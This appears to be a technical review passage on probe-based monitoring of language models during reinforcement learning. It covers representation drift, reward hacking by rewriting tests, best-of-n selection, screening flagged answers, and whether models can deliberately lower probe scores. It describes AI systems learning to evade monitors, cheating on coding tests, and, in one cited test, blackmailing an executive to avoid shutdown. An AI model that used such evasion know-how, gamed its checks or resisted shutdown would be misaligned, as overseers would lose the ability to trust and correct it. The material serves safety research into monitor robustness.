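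Evasion through text can also work against monitors that were not used in training. When a model was trained against one language-model judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges fell by between 30% and 34% on the same runs. This gives some support to the expectation that reinforcement learning will find widely effective evasion, although the monitors here were judges that read text, not probes.

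### Stronger penalties suppress cheating but increase drift

Wong and colleagues varied how much the monitor contributed to the reward by changing the penalty size and the threshold. They also compared a fixed penalty for flagged answers with one proportional to the score. For each setting, they divided the average penalty over the first 20 steps by the rest of the reward.

Runs in which the monitor made up a larger share of the reward ended up hacked less often (a correlation of −0.65). Small or infrequent penalties didn't stop cheating, because the model could take the occasional penalty without having to evade the monitor. But probes with a larger share of the reward also produced more negative drift. That correlation was only −0.24, so the monitor's share accounts for about 6% of the variation in drift and is a poor predictor of drift in any single run.

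The strongest setting, a progressive penalty at double weight, caused a different failure in 40% of its runs: the model stopped solving problems and produced useless answers that the monitor scored low. When nearly every answer loses some reward to the monitor, an answer that fails the task but escapes the penalty can earn more than the other failures in its group, and training then makes it more common. In the runs that collapsed against a probe, drift averaged −0.62, far more than in ordinary hacked runs. Only 12 of the project's 670 runs collapsed this way.

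Removing flagged answers from training, instead of penalizing them, led to no drift, though the model still learned to cheat through semantic evasion.

Making the problems easier reduced cheating without adding any pressure on the probe. Only 60% of unmonitored coding runs ended in hacking, and cheating began to rise sharply about 70 steps later than with the harder problems. Doubling the length of training on the easier problems made little difference, so they seem to have prevented some of the cheating rather than just delayed it.

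The probes in the other two environments were too weak to test Goodhart's law well. Their AUROCs on labelled answers were 0.65 for flattery in medical chat and 0.68 for invented facts in biographies. Used as simple penalties, neither reduced cheating. With easier problems, a lower threshold and removal of flagged answers, the medical probe reduced flattery by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward. The same changes reduced invented facts in biographies by only 9 points. The biography probe's recall was 68% on labelled examples but about 30% on the inventions that emerged during training.

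### Did the model evade the probe, or stop representing cheating as deceptive?

Drift shows that the probe's score changed, but not why. A researcher who had worked on similar experiments offered another explanation in a comment on the team's 2025 post, which compared penalties with removal in an earlier version of the coding environment. According to this account, reinforcement learning first makes the model produce cheating answers, and further training on those answers changes what the model represents as deceptive. The probe's score then falls because the model no longer treats replacing the tests as dishonest, not because training has targeted the probe.

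The commenter tested this with a 20-question quiz on whether overriding an evaluation is acceptable, and measured drift at layer 22 on cheating answers.

| Model | Drift | Quiz answers endorsing the override |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 6 of 20 |
| Reinforcement learning, no probe | −0.17 | 10 of 20 |
| Reinforcement learning, probe penalty | −0.25 | 14 of 20 |
| Imitation of the probe-penalty model's answers | −0.27 | 12 of 20 |
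| Imitation of cheating answers that the original model wrote on request | −0.13 | 10 of 20 |

The imitation results are the strongest evidence. In the first of these tests, the commenter trained the original model to reproduce the answers of models that had learned to evade the probe. This training used no probe or reward, but it produced as much drift as the original reinforcement learning. Training on the text alone was therefore enough to change the activations, which is consistent with the side-effect formula. Reinforcement learning without a probe penalty also produced about two thirds of the drift.

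The probe penalty still seems to matter because it influences which cheating answers the model learns to write. The commenter thinks answers that pass the probe are more deceptive in style and that training on them changes the model more. The quiz is too short to establish this firmly, since a difference between 10 and 14 answers out of 20 could be chance.

The drift is concentrated at layer 22, which fits both accounts. Layer 22 is the monitored layer, but the researchers chose it because it best separated deceptive from honest answers, so a change in what the model represents as deceptive should be easiest to see there. The follow-up also found a large shift at layer 27, which was of similar size in models trained without a monitor.

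This explanation fits less well with the runs in which cheating never took hold. The low-threshold run had no cheating answers to learn from, yet its drift reached −0.2. The cheating probe suppressed cheating on new seeds, but the drift was still −0.32. In such runs, training favoured honest answers that the probe happened to score low, which could have shifted the activations as a side effect without changing the model's disposition towards cheating. A direct test would be to repeat the runs with the probe on a frozen copy and measure drift in the trained model. If the drift stayed the same, feedback from the trained model's activations would not be needed to explain it.

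The commenter agrees with Wong and colleagues that developers should check whether a probe still works after training, whatever the reason for its decline, but the reason affects the remedy. If the model has stopped representing cheating as deceptive, a deception probe may still measure deception correctly but no longer be a good proxy for cheating. A new probe fitted to cheating might then work, and training that preserved the model's original representation of cheating might prevent the problem.

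### A concept score in the advantage

A plain linear score has reduced cheating in a similar coding task. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. To find a direction for "shortcut", they wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations, one describing someone exploiting a measure and the other describing someone respecting its purpose. The direction is the average difference between the two sentences' activations over 60 pairs. They never fitted it to examples of cheating in code, but it separated cheating from other answers with an AUROC of 0.97 on one model. Similar directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked cheating less closely.

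During training, Wu and Tang compare each answer's shortcut score with those of the other answers to the same prompt. They express the difference in standard deviations, z, and penalize only answers with a positive z. They tried subtracting α·z from the reward r, and they tried multiplying the reward by a factor that depends on z:

r′ = r · (1 − α·σ(z)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). GRPO then turns these modified rewards into advantages, the weights that it gives to each answer in the update. No gradient passes through the direction. With α = 2, the shares of test answers that cheated successfully were:

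| Model | No penalty | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 64.8% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.9% | 47.8% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 47.9% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 44.0% | 16.0% |

Multiplication also restored much of the models' ability to solve problems honestly. Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of the test problems, compared with 1.2% without the penalty and 15.2% after training in which it could not rewrite the tests. A penalty from a language-model judge reduced cheating to rates fairly close to those with multiplication, 31.6% for Phi-4-mini and 23.6% for Llama.

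The choice of α matters a great deal. For Phi-4-mini, α = 1 left the cheating rate at 84.0%. A successful cheat earns 3.5 before the penalty and 0.94 after it at z = 1, which is still more than the 0.5 for honest code that runs but fails the tests. With α = 2, the same cheat earns −1.62. At that setting, any answer with a positive z loses at least its whole reward, even if it is correct. Surprisingly, this did little harm when the models could not rewrite the tests. Phi-4-mini then solved 15.0% of problems with the penalty and 15.2% without it.

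Wu and Tang presumably read the score after the answer, although their published method describes reading it at the last token of the prompt. That description can't be literally right, because the model processes the prompt before it writes anything. All the answers to one prompt would then have the same score, and none would receive a penalty.

It's unclear whether the remaining cheating involves evasion. Wu and Tang extracted the shortcut direction again after training and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original. But they did this on models trained without the penalty, so the result doesn't show whether the direction stays as stable when its score affects the reward. Both extractions also used the same kind of everyday sentences, so the comparison could miss changes in the model's activations on its own cheating code.

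## Is choosing with a probe safer than training on it?

A developer can use a probe just for selection, choosing among a finished model's answers, samples for a training set, or whole models from separate training runs. Choosing among answers or finished models changes no weights, so the probe stays as accurate on any given text as before. With training samples, the developer only selects what the model learns from, but training on those samples still changes the model's activations.

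The main reason to expect selection to be safer is that it can only pick from candidates that already exist, whereas training can keep adjusting a model until it passes the probe. When the candidates are answers, we can calculate how much this limits the damage.

### How far best-of-n can move the outputs

A model followed by a best-of-n step behaves like a new model that gives high-scoring answers more often. As in the formula for expected quality, it makes an answer at score quantile u about n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The KL divergence from the original model is the average logarithm of this ratio over the chosen answers. For those answers ln u averages −1/n, so the divergence is

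ln n + (n − 1)·(−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

At n = 16 this is 1.84 nats, a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound, although many papers have treated it as exact. Its counterexample is a model with two possible answers, each with probability one half. Choosing the better of 16 samples makes the better answer almost certain, but the divergence is only about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and a larger n cannot raise it above ln 2. The formula is nearly exact when every possible answer is improbable, as is usual for long texts. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 16 and δ = 1 in 100,000, that is less than 0.005 nats.

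*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound, along with bounds for other measures of how far two distributions differ. So best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before. For a probe, this limit may matter more than the average shift. If one answer in a million is a lie that gets a perfect honesty score, best-of-16 raises that frequency to at most 16 in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because training can keep making the lie more common once the model has produced it.

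The benefit is also limited. Beirami and colleagues show that the answer chosen from n samples outscores a fresh answer from the original model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94% at n = 16.

These limits apply to a single round of selection. Suppose the developer trains the model to imitate the chosen answers and then chooses again among the new model's answers. If the imitation is perfect and the probe gives each text the same score as before, two rounds of best-of-16 are equivalent to one round of best-of-256, and k rounds to one round of best-of-16ᵏ.

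| Rounds of best-of-16 | Equivalent single round | Bound on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best of 16 | 1.84 nats |
| 2 | Best of 256 | 4.55 nats |
| 5 | Best of about a million | 12.9 nats |
| 10 | Best of about a trillion | 26.7 nats |

Each later round adds almost ln 16, or 2.77 nats. After five rounds, the one-in-a-million lie could be among the model's most common answers.

With a fixed threshold, the divergence doesn't add up over rounds in this way. If a share q of answers passes and the developer keeps them all, the divergence is ln(1/q). A second round with the same threshold removes nothing, because all of the new model's answers already pass. This again assumes that the scores stay the same. Retraining can change them unless the developer runs the probe on a copy of the original model.

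Selection can help and still have side effects, even when the shift it causes is small. When Prasad and colleagues had a probe choose among 8 corrections instead of 4, the model fixed slightly more invented claims (9% instead of 7%) but left intact fewer of the true claims that the probe had wrongly flagged (9% instead of 15%).

### Choosing among finished models

A 2025 argument uses an invented example to show how choosing among finished models could work where training fails. A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, 10% of which work, and a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. Of 1,000 models trained with randomly chosen ideas, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. The developer can keep training models and discarding the ones that fail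 until one passes, which takes 5.6 runs on average.

The alternative is to add a penalty to the loss for failing the test. The example assumes that the test is easy to get around, because every misaligned model that fails has almost the same weights as a misaligned model that passes. The penalty then makes the 810 misaligned models that would have failed pass without making them aligned. All 1,000 models now pass and 100 are aligned, so the probability that a passing model is aligned is back to about 10%.

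The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, while the 10% is a guess about what gradient descent would do. The guess fits the Zurich and Tübingen experiments with a frozen linear probe, but their results with updated probes show that it doesn't apply to all training on probes.

Selection also needs a fairly good test and a reasonable share of aligned candidates. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

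Critics reply that training and validation differ only in degree. Developers usually look at what failed, change something and try again, which is a slow form of optimization against the test. Even random changes can eventually produce a model that passes. If a developer trains 22 variants of a bad idea, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is a 90% chance that at least one will pass. Proponents of the original argument concede that developers search in this way, but maintain that in ordinary machine learning, overfitting to a validation score is a much smaller problem than overfitting to a training objective.

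The example also assumes that each idea works or fails independently of the others. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps training until a model passes will eventually get one whether or not the ideas work, so that model has a 10% chance of being aligned, no better than after training on the test. The number of failures is still informative, because a model that passes on the first run has a 50% chance of being aligned, while one that passes after one failure has only a 10% chance. Real ideas are probably somewhere between fully independent and all-or-nothing, since the same people and methods produce many of them.

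Another reply is that training on a test might produce more aligned models to begin with. Under any training method,

odds of alignment after a pass = (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models) × odds before the test.

In the example, selection gives odds of 9 × 1/9 = 1, so a model that passes is as likely to be aligned as not. If training on the test makes every model pass, the ratio of pass rates falls to 1, and training does better than selection only if it makes more than 50% of models aligned. If training lowers the ratio from 9 to 3, it does better if more than 25% of models are aligned. Cost also matters, because a developer who can afford only one training run has an 82% chance of ending up with a model that fails the test.

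The equation doesn't show that either method is safer in general. But a developer who uses the test only to choose between models can estimate the ratio of pass rates in advance, at least if labelled examples of both kinds of model exist. Training on the test changes that ratio by an unknown amount, and the developer then needs another test to measure the change.

### One probe as a selector and as a reward

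*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project for a Stanford course, used the same linear probe both for choosing and for training. It tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on a puzzle called Countdown. Each problem gives three or four numbers and a target, and the model has to write an equation that uses every number once and equals the target. A short program can check any answer, so throughout the project the students could compare the probe's score with whether the answer was correct.

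They first trained the model for 100 steps of reinforcement learning, using the program's verdict as the reward. Its success rate on a small test set rose from 28.6% to 53.5%. They then fitted a probe to the layer-16 activation at the end of the model's reasoning to predict whether the answer that followed would be correct. On new problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98. Some of that score comes from distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, but the AUROC still averaged 0.93 among attempts at the same problem.

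The probe worked well as a selector. On 406 new problems, the model's first attempt was correct 54.9% of the time, while the attempt with the highest probe score out of 16 was correct 67.0% of the time, a gain of 12.1 points. A version of the model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 8.6 points the same way. The students also tried sampling only until an attempt scored above 0.95, with a limit of 16 attempts. This was correct 67.5% of the time and needed 6.3 attempts on average, so picking the highest score out of 16 had no advantage over accepting the first score above 0.95. About half of the answers scored above 0.86, and 98% of those were correct.

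In the reward experiments, Yeung and Ramaswamy replaced the program's verdict with the probe's estimated probability that the answer was correct, used this as the reward, and trained for 100 steps. One run started from the model they had fitted the probe on, and the other from the earlier model, before any reinforcement learning.

| Step | Probe score, first run | Accuracy, first run | Probe score, second run | Accuracy, second run |
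|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In the first run, accuracy held steady for about 20 steps and then fell from 0.57 to 0.32 overall, while the probe's score rose to 0.99. In the second run, accuracy fell almost from the start.

This is probably a case of causal Goodhart. Correct answers in the probe's training data tended to be written in a methodical style, and the probe seems to have learned that style along with correctness. To check this, the students counted how many of seven stock features, such as "let me", "step by step" or a numbered list, each attempt contained.

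| | Model trained on the program's verdict | Second run with the probe as reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of features | 2.00 | 4.32 |
| Attempts with at least three | 15% | 100% |
| Correlation with correctness | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Correct answers | 60.7% | 7.7% |

In one attempt from the second run, the model had to make 25 from the numbers 62, 58, 89 and 68. It answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which uses each number once but equals 84. In the first run, the model raised the score in a different way, by writing many answers one after another.

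Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that a probe becomes less safe the more "gradient access" the model has to it. The phrase is loose, because no gradient passed through the probe in any of their experiments. The probe's score was only a number in the reward, so they tested reward pressure. They computed the score from a separate copy of the model but updated that copy to the latest checkpoint every round, so changes in the model's activations could affect later rewards. A fixed copy of the original model would have prevented this. The stock phrases show that at least part of the evasion happened in the text. Scoring the same attempts with the original model would have shown whether the activations had shifted too.

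The project also reports that reward training made the probe's direction partly causal. Before reward training, pushing activations along this direction affected accuracy no more than a random push did. After the first reward run, pushing along it gave accuracy 8.3 points higher than a random push at one of three strengths, but 5.2 points lower at the largest. With about 100 test cases, each difference has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the apparent effect could easily be chance.

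### Keeping the program's verdict in the reward

Two other designs kept the probe in training without a collapse. In the first, the model made eight attempts at each problem, and only the four with the highest probe scores affected the update. The reward was still the program's verdict. Accuracy on the first answer in each attempt was 59.8%, versus 58.3% after ordinary training. The average number of answers per attempt fell from 1.83 to 0.91. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the new style as committing early and getting it right, but an average of 0.91 means that at least 9% of attempts contained no answer.

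In the second design, the reward was the program's score multiplied by the probe's score. The program gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer it can read and 0 for anything else, so a wrong answer earns at most 0.1, whatever its probe score. Accuracy on the first answer was 61.1%. Neither gain was statistically significant when the students counted only one attempt per problem. They also proposed subtracting a baseline from each reward, using the probe's scores on other attempts. On average, this wouldn't change what training favours, but they did not compare it with ordinary training.

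Besides changing the role of the probe, these designs put an exact check of the answer back into the reward, so a wrong answer that fooled the probe gained little or nothing. We therefore can't tell from this project how much of the protection came from using the probe as a filter. A developer with an exact check for deception would have little need for a deception probe. A better test would leave out the exact check and train the model for many rounds on the attempts with the highest probe scores. The best-of-n calculation suggests that this could eventually fail as well.

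The evidence also covers only one puzzle and one reinforcement learning method, and the students ran the reward experiments only on the smaller model.

### Penalizing flagged answers or leaving them out

A developer without an exact check can still use a probe during training by leaving out the answers it flags. In December 2025, Wong and colleagues compared this method, which they call screening, with penalties, using an earlier version of their coding environment. They trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps, three times with each method. Without a monitor, the trained models cheated on about 79% of test problems.

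Penalties prevented cheating better than screening did. With perfect labels in place of a monitor, cheating stayed at about zero with a penalty and reached 0.9% with screening. A linear probe fitted to examples of this kind of cheating had an AUROC of 0.99. None of the three runs with a probe penalty ended in reward hacking, but one of the three with probe screening did. A language-model judge was less accurate, and two of its three screening runs ended in reward hacking. Across all monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four of 15 screening runs and one of 15 penalty runs, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening did less damage to coding ability, which was 2.3 points higher than with penalties from equally accurate monitors.

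Cheating can return even when perfect labels are used to screen the training data, because the labels cover only successful cheats. These are wrong solutions that pass because the model has replaced the tests. Screening leaves in correct solutions where the model also replaced the tests.

Suppose the model gives 16 answers to a problem. Four are correct, four cheat by replacing the tests, and eight are honest failures. One of the correct answers also replaces the tests. A correct answer earns 3.5 and an honest failure 0.5. If a penalty lowers each cheat's reward from 3.5 to 0.5, the average reward is 1.25. The correct answer that replaces the tests is then 2.25 above average, and the four cheats are each 0.75 below it. These five differences add up to −0.75, so on balance the update discourages replacing the tests. If screening removes the cheats instead, the average is 1.5. The only remaining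 answer that replaces the tests is 2 above average, so the update encourages replacing them. When the model later does the same on a problem it can't solve, the result is a cheat.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) used a grading setup modelled on the one from Wong and colleagues. Without safeguards, 98% of answers in steps 31 to 40 defined their own tests, including every correct answer. Only 53% of all answers were cheats in the strict sense, so even perfect screening for cheats would have left 45% that defined their own tests. The experiments also suggest that the size of the penalty matters. When a caught cheat received the same reward as an ordinary failure, between 1% and 21% of answers were still cheats, depending on the run. Cheating disappeared when the reward was lower than for an ordinary failure, and at most 0.12% of answers defined their own tests.

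Screening can also fail when a monitor flags too many answers. In the hacked run with the linear probe, the monitor eventually removed more than half of all answers. The few cheating answers it missed then made up most of what the model learned from.

The larger 2026 study by Wong and colleagues confirmed that screening is weak, since four of ten runs ended in hacking even with perfect labels. But it also found naive probe penalties far less reliable than the 2025 results had suggested, with most runs ending in cheating. The three successes in three runs from 2025 were weak evidence, because a method that works half the time would produce them one time in eight. The later runs were also twice as long. Perhaps more importantly, the 2025 probe had learned from examples of the cheating itself. So had the cheating probe that worked in the larger study, but not the deception probe that mostly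 failed there.

Wong and colleagues now recommend screening over penalties when the monitor is a probe, mainly because screening avoided representation drift. They suggest a low threshold so that the monitor also removes many answers that replace the tests without cheating in the strict sense, though this causes more false alarms. Screening had no advantage when the monitor was a language-model judge. In the biography environment, screening with a probe did slightly worse than a penalty.

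## Does a probe fail differently when the model itself aims to defeat it?

Training and selection can produce a model that evades a probe without aiming to. In adversarial Goodhart, the model does aim to defeat the probe. Error rates measured on ordinary labelled lies may then no longer apply, because the model can choose lies it expects the probe to miss.

### Finding a probe's errors by accident or on purpose

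Suppose again that deceptive texts have probe scores distributed as N(+2, 1) and the probe flags everything above zero, so it misses 2.3% of lies. Reinforcement learning can make the missed lies more common, but only after the model produces them by chance. An agent that can predict the probe's score could choose them in advance. If it has 100 independent chances to lie, needs to lie only once, and picks the chance with the lowest predicted score, it will evade the probe about 90% of the time, assuming its predictions are accurate.

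| Correlation between predicted and actual scores | Chance that the lie passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | About 20% |
| 0.8 | About 50% |
| 1 | 90% |

The probe gives each text the same score in every row and would still catch 97.7% of randomly chosen lies. The agent can evade it by choosing its text, without changing its activations on any particular text.

Deliberate evasion should also depend on what the model believes about the probe. A model that aims to defeat probes could lie only when it expects none, or adapt to one that never affected its training. If the evasion arose because training happened to exploit a probe's errors, it should persist whether or not the model expects a probe. Researchers can look for dependence on beliefs by changing what they tell the model about the probe while leaving the probe unchanged.

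### Gradient descent as an adversary without a goal

Gradient descent through a linear probe pushes activations directly against the probe's weight vector w, as an attacker who knew w would. It can therefore find the probe's errors about as efficiently as the attacker could, even though it has no goal and the model may represent nothing about the probe. But gradient descent stops when training ends, whereas a model that aims to defeat probes could keep adapting to each new one the developer fits.

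Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term adversarial Goodhart for failures caused by an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. In one of their examples, a teacher changes students' grades. They call this metric manipulation if the teacher is the regulator, and adversarial if someone else regulates the teacher. Metric manipulation is a form of causal Goodhart in which the regulator changes the measure without affecting the goal. Gradient descent is the developer's own tool, so under this definition, training that shifts activations to where a frozen probe no longer flags them is metric manipulation, even if the developer didn't intend it.

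Among adversarial cases, they also distinguish adversarial misalignment from the cobra effect. In adversarial misalignment, the agent acts knowing that the regulator will select on the measure, as a model might if it expected a probe to screen it before release. In a cobra effect, the regulator offers an incentive and the agent collects it in an unwanted way. The name comes from a story about colonial India, where people supposedly bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. A probe penalty could have this effect on a model that seeks reward.

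*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses "adversarial" more loosely, for any optimizer that actively exploits the gap between proxy and objective. Its example is a model that human feedback has trained to be agreeable, where "the training signal itself acts as the adversary." *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) lists accidental steering and adversarial misalignment as separate failure modes. The narrower usage is more helpful for probes because the remedies differ. A developer can end direct gradient pressure by taking the probe out of the loss, but this doesn't remove a goal the model already has.

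Gradient descent might also produce an agent. *Embedded Agency* warns that a search over a rich enough space can find solutions that are themselves optimizers, with an incentive to look aligned. Such a model might protect itself from training. The probe loss in the Llama 3 study is zero for scores of −1 or lower, so that term would not correct a model that could keep its scores below −1 while lying. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) mentions the related risk that a model with control over its activations could influence the gradients computed from them.

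### Why selection loses its advantage

In the example of choosing among 1,000 finished models, a model that passed the test had a 50% chance of being aligned, because only 10% of the 900 misaligned models passed. If misaligned models learn to pass 90% of the time, 810 of them pass alongside the 90 aligned ones, and the chance falls to 90/900, or 10%. This equals the share of aligned models before the test, so passing is no longer evidence that a model is aligned.

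The filter also loses value if only some misaligned models adapt. In this table, those that adapt pass 90% of the time and the rest pass 10%.

| Misaligned models that adapt | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Share of passing misaligned models that adapted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% |
| 10% | 36% | 50% |
| 50% | 17% | 90% |
| All | 10% | 100% |

The filter mostly removes misaligned models that don't try to pass, so those that remain are disproportionately ones that evade it. If every misaligned model adapts, the overall pass rate rises from 18% to 90%, and the average number of training runs needed to get a pass falls from 5.6 to 1.1. Better training methods would also raise the pass rate, so the developer could easily mistake evasion for progress.

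Selection seemed safer than training because the developer could estimate in advance how often misaligned models pass the probe. That estimate fails if it comes from misaligned models that weren't trying to pass. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as frequent, but this limit is also little protection if the model already tells an undetectable lie one time in ten.

### Incentive and knowledge

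To defeat a probe deliberately, a model needs an incentive, some knowledge of the detector and some control over its own activations. In most experiments, researchers supply the incentive in the prompt. Lindsey (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026) told Claude models to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". On average, the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. In Claude Opus 4.1, promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction. Prompts that only mentioned the word in a positive or negative phrase had a weaker effect or none.

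There is less evidence about incentives that come from the model itself. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model didn't, but its activations contained patterns for "fake" and "fictional" before it had written anything. When the researchers turned off the patterns related to being tested, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising the test. The model may just act differently in what it takes to be fiction, so this doesn't show that it wanted to mislead its testers. But an agent would need to recognise a test in order to evade it.

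*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* mentions agents that read a verifier's source code to extract the expected outputs. A probe's weights would be much less useful to a model, because it can't look up its own activations as it can a file. It would need what Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, call privileged access, the use of information about its internal states that an observer could not recover from the text. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that some apparent privileged access isn't evidence of introspection, because it follows from the architecture: a model already computes in its own representational space. But a model that could lower a deception score would be a problem for the operator whether or not it did so by introspection.

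### Control on request

Kowalski and colleagues tested 25 open-weight models, with 4 billion to 744 billion parameters, on a copying task like Lindsey's. All could strengthen a concept such as "bread" when asked, and most could lower it to about the level it had when the prompt didn't mention it. Most could also adjust its strength when asked to think at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4. None could confine the change to a particular layer.

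This control affected linear probes. In nine models, the researchers set the probes to raise a false alarm on 1% of copies made without an instruction. The probes caught nearly all cases of "think about" in most of the models, but only 5% to 21% of cases of "do not think about".

This isn't yet evasion, because no behaviour depended on the concept. A model can copy a sentence about a bus without thinking about bread, so if it stops thinking about bread, the probe may be right not to flag it. To evade a deception probe, a lying model has to lower its score while still using whatever information the lie requires. Kowalski and colleagues also note that deception may be harder to control than simple concepts, and that anyone reading their prompts would see the instruction to hide a thought.

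A model also seems able to control only part of its activations. Anthropic reports that Claude can change a small set of internal patterns on request, each linked to a word, but has trouble changing others. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), reports that these patterns typically account for only 6–7% of the variance of a concept's direction. A change confined to that part would still shift the output of a probe that reads the whole direction, but only about a quarter as far (√0.065 ≈ 0.25) as an equally large change along w. The models also did not fully suppress a concept when told to ignore it. They represented it less than when told to think about it, but more than when nobody had mentioned it.

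### Control from feedback

A model might also learn to control a probe's score by trial and error. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* that models could do this after seeing example sentences with labels computed from the models' own activations. Aoki and colleagues object that the models may have worked out from the examples what type of sentence to write. If the high-scoring examples describe kind acts, for instance, a model can write about another kind act without access to its activations.

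To rule this out, they had four models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and showed them a score after each turn. The models had to maximize the score, which rewarded one label of a probe in some sessions, rewarded the opposite label in others, and was random in the rest. In the sentiment test, the probe's output rose over the turns under all three scoring schemes, so most of the change did not come from the feedback. Some differences between the schemes were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent across models and datasets.

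In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) compared how well models control their activations by choosing what to write with how well they control them when the text is fixed. They used 42 scores, most of them hard to guess from the text, scaled so that nearly all ordinary sentences fall within a 100-point range. When models could write their own sentences, the best one moved its scores by 24 points on average. But it moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so it needed no special access to its own activations.

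When the sentence was held fixed, seven of ten models showed no control over their probe scores. Qwen3.5-27B did best of the other three, but its results when trying to raise the scores and when trying to lower them were only 1.8 points apart. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, that gap is about 0.08 standard deviations. The score of an average lie in the worked example would have to move by 2 standard deviations to pass the probe.

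The researchers then used sentences that safety monitors already flagged, such as false statements for a truthfulness monitor. These monitors were attention probes for six concepts, including deception. No model lowered the monitors' scores on average. Qwen3.5-27B showed about one point of control, but only by raising the scores. Letting the models reason before repeating the sentence produced no lasting control.

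Telling the models what the monitor detected and suggesting a mental strategy didn't help them lower the scores either. In some models, the instruction to lower the score raised it. One would expect an agent that can use knowledge of a detector to do better. However, the monitors' scores on a fixed sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, even with random feedback. For an operator with a fixed threshold, this drift is a bigger concern in long conversations than a model deliberately shifting its score by a point or two.

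Together, the two neurofeedback studies suggest that models can currently influence a probe much more effectively by choosing what to write than by controlling their activations on a given text. Similarly, in reinforcement learning with a probe penalty, evasion appeared in the text first.

### What has changed since 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says its results probably don't capture adversarial Goodhart, because its models, with at most 6 billion parameters, were not powerful enough for adversarial strategies. It warns that its curves might not hold for models that are. Later models can recognise staged tests and represent a concept internally without writing about it. In Claude Opus 4.1, this representation fades to its baseline level by the final layer, so a probe there could miss what a probe at a middle layer would detect. But none of these results shows a model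 deciding on its own to defeat a probe and succeeding.

The results on control come from ordinarily trained models whose weights stayed fixed while researchers gave them instructions or feedback. Models trained specifically to evade monitors are much better at it, and Baldelli and colleagues cite work in which the evasion extended to monitors not used in training. The probe-penalty experiments fall between these two cases, because their training rewarded answers that passed the probe but was meant to reduce cheating.

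Evidence is mixed on whether control grows with capability. Kowalski and colleagues found no relation between control and model size, and newer models in most families scored lower. Lindsey likewise found a larger gap between "think" and "don't think" in earlier Claude models, but Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models tended to be better at bringing a concept to mind. The trend is clearer within a single model's training. On Kowalski and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, two Olmo models scored between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training and about 0.4 at the end, though no stage of training targeted this ability.

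Baldelli and colleagues tested only models with 9 to 32 billion parameters and don't rule out stronger control in more capable ones. Kowalski and colleagues consider their estimates a lower bound, since they neither trained the models for control nor searched for better prompts. They recommend measuring control in each new generation of models, but not training against the benchmark, because that could hide the ability without removing it.

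## Do more capacity or more detectors raise the cost of evasion?

A developer worried that a model will evade a linear probe can train a higher-capacity probe or combine several detectors. Either change can make monitoring more accurate on ordinary text, but its effect on evasion depends on the kind of optimization pressure and on how often the detectors make the same mistakes.

### How richer probes differ from linear ones

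A linear probe adds up a separate contribution from each number in the activation, so unlike an MLP probe, it can't flag both the very high and the very low values of one number.

A polynomial probe gets a curved boundary by multiplying numbers in the activation together. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, use the score

b + w·h + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ · (uₖᵣ·h)ᵏ,

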